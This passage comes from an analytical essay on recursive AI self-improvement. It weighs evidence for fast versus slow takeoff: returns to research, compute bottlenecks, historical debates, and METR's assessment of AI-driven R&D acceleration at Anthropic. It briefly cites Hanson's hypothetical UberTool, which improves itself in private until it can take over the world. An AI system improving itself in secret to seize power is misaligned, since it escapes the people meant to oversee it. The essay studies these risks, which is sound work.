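The starting numbers are also uncertain. According to a later essay from Epoch AI, published estimates of how fast software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including margins of error. Several estimates of r assume about 3 times a year. The essay's author now thinks 10 is more likely, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In the formula above, moving from 3 to 10 roughly doubles r.

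But much of this progress may not come from research in the model's sense. The same essay describes experiments comparing the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. At a small scale, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance. With 30 times as much compute, it needed 26 times less. The Transformer became more valuable as developers trained bigger models, without any new discovery, and the usual method counts that increase as new software progress. If hardware stopped growing, those gains would stop too, so the historical data would overstate r for AI research on fixed hardware.

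These experiments were small, and applying their results to modern models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. Better training data could also explain fast progress. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. This apparent gain in efficiency depends on already having the teacher, and distillation doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher.

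Research input is no easier to measure than software progress. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in every Transformer, which became popular through computer vision. Counting one company's staff and computers leaves out what it learns from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies have, so including it would lower the growth rate of R and raise r. The data are also mostly growth rates averaged over several years, so it is hard to tell whether r has changed.

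The model itself may fail when research input rises very quickly. The number of human researchers has grown over years, but AI could multiply the effective workforce by hundreds in a short time. With λ above zero and no other limit, the equation implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress immediately. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

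More controlled experiments could resolve some of this. Epoch AI's essay suggests repeating the comparison of old and new designs at larger scales, measuring progress in post-training separately, and finding out how progress changes when researchers are short of compute. To study the last question, experimenters could randomly assign compute budgets to teams working on the same research task. Training old and new algorithms on the same data, and the same algorithm on old and new data, would show how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from better data. None of these experiments requires a self-improving AI, and each would provide more evidence about r than running a loop for a few more rounds after it has levelled off. But testing whether small-scale results hold at the frontier would take as much compute as training a frontier model, which few organisations could afford.

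### A large speed-up even when r is 0.7

Progress could be fast even if r is below 1. If AI takes over AI research, R jumps as soon as the AI researchers start work, and progress speeds up whatever r is. The value of r determines whether progress then keeps speeding up or slows down.

Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI systems can already do the work of AI researchers, and this automation cuts the time for the first doubling of AI software to one month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes roughly 30 times as good in about 300 days. They estimate, very roughly, that this matches a year of today's progress in leading AI systems from all sources, including better and more numerous chips, although their example involves no new chips.

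Forethought's later model starts with faster progress. In its scenario, each researcher at an AI company is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress would speed up by less than that, because the systems would duplicate some work and have to share the same computers. A simple formula puts the speed-up in software progress at about 15 times, and surveys of a few AI researchers gave figures from 10 to 28. The model uses a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

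With r set to 0.7 and everything else kept at its median value, this model gives about 14 doublings of software in the first year and only four or five in the second, compared with four a year at the recent rate. Progress would return to roughly its old pace, but only after more than three years' worth of software progress in one year. These figures depend on the model's guesses and on its assumption that people never pause the process to check it. With an initial speed-up of 2 instead of 8, there would be far fewer doublings in the first year.

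Even a reliable finding that r is below 1 would therefore not rule out a short, large jump. Its size would depend on how much research AI can do when it takes over the work, which a plateau in a small loop doesn't measure.

### Compute as the other input

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computers. A common way to include them is to write research input as

$$R = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha},$$

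where L is the work of researchers, human or AI, C is the compute for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. If AI multiplies L while C stays fixed, the returns that decide whether progress accelerates fall from λ/β to αλ/β. Forethought's median values are λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, which give 1.2. If α were one third, the result would be 0.8, and progress would slow down.

The bottleneck could be harder than this. In the formula above, enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. Economists often use a more general formula with a parameter ρ, which for equal weights is

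$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho}+\tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When ρ is below zero, each extra unit of labour adds less to R than the one before. If L and C both start at 1 and only L grows, R can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Researchers at Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, a value that would limit the speed-up to about 6 times. Other economic estimates of ρ imply limits between 2 and 100 times.

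*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by a co-author of Forethought's 2025 report, argues that these estimates apply poorly to AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed.

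Sceptics can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, so they grow with the frontier. The essay's answer is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, because the largest runs grew faster than total compute. This answer would be strong if researchers' discoveries had driven the improvement, but it is weaker if much of the measured progress came from training old designs at larger scale, as the Transformer comparison suggests.

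A comment below the essay challenges the formula with a hypothetical world that has today's computers but only one AI researcher, who thinks a tenth as fast as a normal person. With ρ at −0.4 and both inputs starting at 1, the formula would predict that even billions of superintelligent assistants could make his research only a few times faster. Today's AI companies, with ordinary employees, already work much faster than that. The limit on the speedup depends on how short of labour research is at the start, which nobody has measured well.

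The essay puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hardly slow the early stages but could become a constraint once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The essay gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. Epoch AI's essay predicts that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but its estimate of about 15% for software progress of a similar size still falls within that range.

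METR's speedrun test suggests that compute isn't always the main constraint. The agents used most of their budgets on experiments, but a shortage of good ideas seems to have limited them more than compute did.

### The time each generation takes

The equation for S treats progress as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made the researchers better, but someone first has to build the improvement into a working system. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time. Infinite growth by a fixed date would require this time to shrink towards zero, which he doubts is possible. If a generation always took at least a month, there would be at most twelve in a year. If S doubled each generation, twelve generations would still multiply it by 4,096, so a minimum generation time prevents infinite growth without necessarily making progress slow.

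The generation time varies greatly with what the loop changes. Ord says that redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, better pre-training takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to saturate soon if nothing else improves. ELITE, the coding agent that improved itself without task scores, is consistent with this. It finished a run in about five hours and made most of its gain in the first generation. More of these fast rounds couldn't replace training a better model, which is much slower.

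Training runs could get shorter. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month run whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient. Developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Each generation would improve by less than it could have, but the next would come sooner. Adding retraining to Forethought's later model did not change its main conclusion that more than three years of AI progress in one year is likely and more than ten is unlikely.

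Ord also warns against inferring too much from any measured return. An explosion depends on how the returns and the generation time change over the whole course of improvement, and a measurement covers only part of it. Returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are evidence against one, but returns can later rise or fall. In Forethought's own model, r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits. Even a small loop that met all four requirements would therefore measure r only for the range of ability it covered. For today's small models, that range is far below the level at which AI could take over the research.

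## What fast and slow takeoff views predict for weak systems

Today's small loops level off far below the ability of a human AI researcher. Whether this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on what each side of the takeoff debate expected of such weak systems. The two sides argued over a self-improving program that stalled long before anyone built a loop from a language model.

### Eurisko

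In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by making small changes to the code that defined mathematical concepts. This worked well at first, because a small change to the code for one concept often produced another sensible concept. Then AM stalled. In his paper *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics (rules of thumb) for the fields it had opened up. He therefore had his next program, Eurisko, explore heuristics as another subject, which was much harder than he had expected.

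Eurisko had heuristics for particular tasks, heuristics for proposing new heuristics, and heuristics that could modify any of these, including themselves. For example, it went from "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". It worked on chip design and on Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships, and became Traveller champion without having played a human before. Its creator, Lenat, weeded out bad heuristics and reportedly gave himself about 60% of the credit for the winning fleet, so Eurisko did not improve entirely by itself. Eventually its changes to itself stopped leading to enough further changes, and Lenat could not get it going again.

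Lenat concluded that Eurisko had too little knowledge. He then built Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand, which he hoped would one day let a program learn by reading and asking questions. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that Eurisko lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus does. Eurisko could rewrite any of its rules, but it chose the rewrites blindly or by simple procedures. The economist Robin Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and pointed out that if knowledge matters more than design, an AI has less to gain from redesigning itself.

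One stalled program can't settle this, but language models offer some further evidence. They have absorbed far more knowledge than Cyc held, yet their self-improvement loops still level off, so a lack of general knowledge can't be the only cause. By the 2000s, stalls like Eurisko's were familiar enough that some AI researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Yudkowsky instead concluded that Eurisko had been too weak for its ability to rewrite itself to matter.

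### A chain reaction below the critical point

Yudkowsky's argument begins with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When it processes its own code, it normally gets faster but no better at finding speed-ups, so a second pass changes nothing. He then supposes that the compiler usually runs out of time before it has tried every speed-up, so that a faster version finds more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second adds 4 percentage points and the third 0.8. The total speed-up approaches 20/(1 − 0.2), or 25%.

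This is the series g + gq + gq² + … with q = 0.2. Yudkowsky calls the ratio k, after the nuclear physics term for the average number of further fissions each fission causes. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. One more pull of twelve inches brought k to 1.0006, and the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down. If k had been 0.9994, the count would have levelled off again.

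Someone who knew only the earlier plateaus might have concluded that the pile could never sustain a reaction. If self-improvement works similarly, the plateaus of weak systems could be just as misleading.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the case for a low k, which is that most problems require exponentially more work for each further step of progress. An AI that puts a million units of work into itself might gain only log₁₀(1,000,000), or 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 units would raise the gain only to 6.000003. Yudkowsky argues for a k well above 1 because an AI could improve the thing that does the improving, whereas people reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge or rewire their own brains. He adds that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain, though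 he admits that his short version of this argument is greatly oversimplified.

He also accepts that nobody understands AI well enough to calculate k the way Fermi did. The analogy is inexact, because uranium atoms keep splitting in the same way, while nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

In one respect, the analogy fits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they emerged. If the other neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

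AI also has quick loops, such as rewriting a scaffold, and slow ones, such as training a new model. If k is below 1 for the quick loops but slightly above 1 once new models are included, progress will accelerate, but only as fast as new models can be trained. Plateaus in scaffold loops are therefore some evidence that current models can't take off within days just by rewriting the software around them, but they aren't evidence that k is below 1 for the whole process.

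### Hanson's storms of improvement

Hanson expected plateaus for a different reason. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those same tools, and plans to continue in private until it can take over the world. He observes that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

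Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart led a skilled group for years, aiming to build tools that would help them build better tools. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He applies the same idea to AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), arguing that if innovation consists mostly of small steps, human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

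Yudkowsky answered that a mouse isn't recursive enough. It might make an engineer 10% better at some tasks, but it doesn't design the next mouse. He said the outcome could have been very different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for modern computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only the improvement that goes back into making better tools counts, and that most office work contributes nothing to making them.

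Engelbart's project has the same limitation as most small loops. The people doing the improving stayed much the same, so the project is good evidence that better tools alone don't cause an explosion, but weak evidence about an improver that gets smarter. Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), accepts that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be something new. But he counts dozens of new factors over the last few million years and only three sudden, lasting rises in growth, which came with humans, farming and industry. He concludes that one more factor is unlikely to cause a fourth. This is a reasonable starting point, though three events are a small sample and the result depends on what counts as a factor.

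Hanson's *Foom Update* (2022) adds that the leading AI systems of the time had done "basically zero" self-improvement, so their success was little evidence for an intelligence explosion. That argument is much weaker now that researchers have built hundreds of self-improvement loops, although Hanson would have predicted that these loops level off as they do.

### Mediocre before great

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will come to improve AI, but doubts that this will happen abruptly. He argued in 2018 that AI systems that are mediocre at self-improvement should exist before systems that are great at it. The mediocre ones would speed up research somewhat, so the great ones would arrive in a world that was already changing quickly. On this view, weak loops level off too, but each generation of models should visibly strengthen them.

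In a 2022 exchange with defenders of Yudkowsky's position, Christiano described AI research as one job among many. He expected AI to get good at it around the same time as at other skilled work, and to take it over piece by piece. He thinks k will already be above 1 well before takeoff, while progress is accelerating but still slow compared with human abilities, so passing 1 would not be a special event.

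However, the order in which systems appear doesn't determine how much time will separate them. AlphaZero was mediocre at chess for only a few hours before it became great. Christiano expects a longer interval for economic reasons. When many people work on a valuable problem, they find small gains as these become available, which leaves few large jumps for later. He therefore expected single innovations in using large models to cut the computing needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, not 100. He also predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work, with a median guess of about a trillion. Both predictions could be wrong, but testing them would require data from the whole industry.

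### Lossy self-improvement

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano made these arguments before AI agents did much research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, makes the strongest current case that the feedback will stay weak. In March 2026 he listed three requirements for an explosion: the loop must be closed, so that models keep producing better models; each gain must lead to a larger one; and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects models to become central to AI development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three conditions and make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

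The friction he considers most important comes from adding agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents working at once. Some people can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of useful tasks for three hundred every day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law from computer science. If a share p of the work can be divided among n agents, and the rest can't be divided at all, the speed-up is

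$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}.$$

When p is 90%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast.

Lambert also doubts that agents can handle competing goals. He says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when improving it without harming other abilities. An agent that lowers one error score isn't doing that job. Because people decide who gets the computers, he thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to do research from start to finish.

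His earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), suggests checking this by looking at how companies divide their computing power. If research fed back strongly into itself, they would put a growing share into research. If they instead devote a growing share to serving customers, the returns they see are probably more ordinary. This evidence is imperfect, because a company may need revenue from customers to pay for research.

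A chain reaction can sustain itself despite losses, as Fermi's pile did even though well over half of the roughly 2.4 neutrons released by each fission were lost without causing another. Lambert therefore needs to show that the losses bring k below 1. The standard economic model already includes duplicated work among parallel researchers, which lowers λ, and Forethought's median values still put r slightly above 1.

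The undivided share of the work can also shrink. If AI systems learn to choose tasks and combine results, p might rise from 90% to 99%, which would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. Lambert thinks models will soon have the same difficulty organising agents that people have. METR's NanoGPT experiment gives his view some support, since GPT-5.5 mostly recombined a few settings. But the experiment's result comes from one model, and the next model may produce more varied ideas.

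A reader of the March essay objected that better models will create almost unlimited training data in mathematics, where computers can check the results, and that this will overcome the friction. The long self-play experiment with Lean tested something close to this, and its progress slowed even with a perfect checker.

Lambert's prediction of linear progress is hard to test because it doesn't specify a measure. The same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another, as with Elo ratings and playing strength. The frictions he describes are good reasons to expect less acceleration than a simple model without them would predict, but they don't establish that there will be no acceleration.

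### What a plateau does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a plateau on someone who is undecided between the two views:

$$\frac{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{plateau})}{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{plateau})}=\frac{P(\text{slow})}{P(\text{fast})}\times\frac{P(\text{plateau}\mid\text{slow})}{P(\text{plateau}\mid\text{fast})}.$$

If the fast and slow takeoff views both gave a plateau a probability of 95%, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1, and seeing a plateau wouldn't change the odds between them. If slow takeoff gave it 95% and fast takeoff only 80%, the ratio would be 1.19, and even odds would become about 54 to 46 in favor of slow takeoff. A plateau would favor the view that returns to research are too weak for any explosion only slightly more. If that view gave a plateau 99%, even odds between it and fast takeoff would become about 55 to 45.

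The 80% is only an illustration, but believers in fast takeoff were not certain that weak systems would stall. In the discussion under *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, a proposal to rebuild Lenat's program, Yudkowsky wrote that anything even marginally more impressive than earlier attempts had a "noticeable subjective probability" of going badly wrong. Each such system that stalls is therefore slight evidence against his view at the time. If "noticeable" meant 5% and slow takeoff made a plateau certain, one plateau would shift even odds only to about 51 to 49 in favor of slow takeoff.

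Repeated plateaus in similar models are weaker evidence than the same number of independent plateaus. Ten independent ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would turn even odds into 85 to 15. But someone who gave a weak system a 20% chance of running away was mostly unsure where the threshold lies, so once one loop has stalled, another loop with a similar model will probably stall too, whichever view is right. The tenth plateau in a model with 7 billion parameters therefore adds almost nothing, though a plateau in a much stronger model is a new test.

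A loop that did not level off would be much more informative. Using the same numbers, that outcome has a 5% probability under slow takeoff and 20% under fast takeoff, so observing it would move even odds to 80 to 20 in favour of fast takeoff.

### Whether a threshold can be tested from below

Critics of the threshold view complain that no result could count against it. Its proponents can say that any loop that stalls was below the threshold, and by the time a loop doesn't stall, it may be too late to learn from it. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Fermi had a precise model and predicted the outcome in advance, while Yudkowsky told Fermi's story without having such a model. In the 2022 exchange, Christiano asked the other side for predictions about the next five years. Someone on that side replied that he found it easier to predict the result of a specific experiment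 than what the whole field would achieve.

But a theory with a threshold can make predictions below it, as Fermi's did. Early in the experiment, he pointed to where on the chart the neutron count would level off, and he was right. Below the critical point, each stray neutron starts a chain that produces 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, counting itself. If k stays constant, the same formula gives the ceiling of a self-improvement loop and the number of rounds needed to get close to it.

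| k | Ceiling, as a multiple of the first gain | Rounds needed for 95% of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 |
| 1 or more | None | – |

A loop that approaches the threshold should therefore run longer and reach a higher plateau. Researchers who measured k for successive models could estimate when it would pass 1, at least if it rose steadily. Yudkowsky asked for something like this in 2013. He proposed that each side write down its curve for the returns on reinvestment so that people could test the curves against history and rule some out, and estimates of r are the closest anyone has come to doing that.

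Defenders of the threshold view can reply that weak systems may lack the crucial ability, as chimpanzees lack the ability to do science. One defender said in the 2022 exchange that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with others, such as the one between chimpanzees and humans. If an ability of that kind appears suddenly, small loops may show no sign of it beforehand. If this reply is right, the plateaus are not evidence for or against the threshold view.

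### Observations that would tell the views apart

The most useful evidence would come from running the same loop with successively stronger models, on tasks whose score has no maximum. If takeoff is slow, results should change gradually from one model to the next. Fast takeoff is compatible with little change over many models and then a jump.

| What to compare across models | If takeoff will be slow | If takeoff will be fast | Results so far |
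|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds before the loop levels off | A gradual increase | Little change, then a jump | Mixed |
| Height of the plateau | A gradual rise | Small rises, then a jump | Usually higher for stronger models |
| Skill at improving AI systems | A gradual rise | Very little, then a jump | Often better in stronger models, with too few models to show the shape |

Researchers should look for smoothness in k, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, rather than in the plateau's height. If k rises by equal steps from 0.80 to 0.95 to 1.10, the plateau's height goes from 5 to 20 times the first gain, and then the plateau disappears. Anyone watching only the plateau would see a sudden break. The abruptness of takeoff would then depend on how quickly k moves past 1 and how long each round takes.

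Another test changes the improver directly. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asks how much chip development would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from ten years in the future. A larger change in speed would mean stronger feedback. This was a thought experiment, but researchers can run the test on AI agents by giving the same research task to an older and a newer model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run with a frozen first agent was a small version of this test, and it gained less than the full loop.

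Existing comparisons give conflicting results on whether larger models improve for more rounds. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the generation-verification gap grew with pre-training compute, but it closed about as fast in large models as in small ones. In R-Zero, the smallest model began to decline after one round and a larger one only after three. These loops trained models to solve problems, so neither result measures k for AI research.

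Stronger models reach higher plateaus much more consistently. The clearest case is Anthropic's training-code task, where the speed-up grew sharply within a year. Christiano predicted this kind of visible strengthening. But we can't tell from the oldest and newest models alone whether the rise was steady or came mostly from one model, so the results of the models in between matter more for this question than the total gain.

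In a few results, skill at improving seems to appear only above a threshold of model capability. STOP's improver got better only with the stronger model, and in Xue and Yang's experiment only the strongest model did better with its own process than with a fixed one. But each comparison covers only two or three models, and because a model must get many steps right to complete such a process, a gradual rise in reliability per step can look like a sudden new ability. *MetaRSI / RSI2* also provides evidence against a threshold, since six frontier models that edited their own scaffolds gained about as much as a much smaller model did.

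Together, these comparisons slightly favour the slow view. Suppose visible strengthening has a probability of 90% under the slow view and 60% under the fast view, since k could also rise for a while before a jump. Seeing it would then move even odds to 60 to 40 in favour of the slow view, a larger shift than the plateaus produced. These probabilities are again only illustrative. People also trained each of the stronger models, so the comparisons don't measure the feedback from one model to the next.

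## Self-improvement across a whole AI laboratory

An AI company is also a self-improvement loop. Its models help its researchers build the next model, which then helps them build the one after that. Unlike R-Zero, which had only the base model it started from, a company adds new data, computing power and human judgement in every round, and can often buy or hire more of whatever runs short.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

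The most detailed outside evidence about this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what it saw, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on headcount, computing power and training efficiency, and about 15 interviews with staff.

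The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

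Much of the evidence comes from models that outsiders can't test. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores from unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models.

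METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If that is right, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than progress overall. For example, if larger training runs supplied half of the earlier progress and still supply the same amount each year, everything else would have to advance 2.8 times as fast as before to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

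METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. People still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

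METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments. It found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How firm the doubling is

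Outsiders can check only part of this. METR reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

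The figure of 1.9 also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast and could explain the lower estimate.

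The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Small loops also do best on tasks that are easy to check. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents ran hundreds of experiments competently but could not write an acceptable research paper.

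There is less reason to suspect that Anthropic exaggerated its progress. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. AI companies don't pay METR for its evaluations, though they do give it access to their models.

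In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's tests of public models and found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This supports the claim that models are becoming more useful to researchers, but it doesn't show how much faster the researchers now work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

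Anthropic's staff report far larger effects than the index shows. In informal polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

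The amount of code is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

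Anthropic said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the ratings behind these figures came from Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, but half a year of ratings is a weak basis for that forecast. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

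A company short of computing power for experiments can hand a great deal of work to AI without speeding up nearly as much. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's version of the formula that combines labour and compute, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute a weight of 0.45. If compute stays the same, making labour 12 times as productive makes progress only 3.9 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour. The staff's claims could therefore be less far off than they appear beside METR's figure.

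Tadepalli mainly argues that research compute probably grew. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because companies also use many chips for experiments that never go into a released model. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has more reason to buy compute for testing their ideas. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, not 80%.

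If Anthropic bought this extra compute because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, the compute can be counted as part of AI's contribution to the faster pace. But the purchase required money and chips from outside the research process, so Tadepalli's lower share is the better guide to whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed set of computers.

### Breaking the feedback into parts

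Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, offer a way to estimate how strong this feedback is. An improvement in software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves the software again. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these effects. It plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, so it can have the same symbol:

$$k = r \times a \times b.$$

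Here r is the returns to research, and a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number of index points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, is b. If k is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stop growing.

The researchers set r at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated b at about 6.5 from the past relationship between training compute and index scores. The threshold for a is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their figure of 15% per index point.

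They estimate a by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave engineers no clear benefit and that productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three parts gives a k of about 0.56, so by this estimate the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

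That result could easily be too low or too high. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and k about 1.2, which is above the threshold. But they consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. If the true gain in labour is twofold, and labour has Tadepalli's weight of 0.55, k falls to about 0.15.

The claim that the feedback is getting stronger has better support. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over several years probably understates the current value of a. Even a k above 1 might not last. AI is likely to help most with the parts of model training that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new architectures. As with the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up, the gains then run out unless something improves the other parts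 too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

The acceleration could also be narrow. A company's models might rapidly get better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, and so speed up part of AI research, while other abilities improve at the old pace. An index of easily checked tasks would not distinguish this from a broad acceleration.

### A speed-up that doesn't sustain itself

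A company can work twice as fast for years without being close to an explosion. If it introduces a new tool that never improves, the pace jumps and then gradually falls back as ideas get harder to find. If its models keep improving and k is below 1, the pace can stay higher for as long as the company keeps adding staff, chips and data at the old rate. The pace keeps rising without those additions only when k is above 1.

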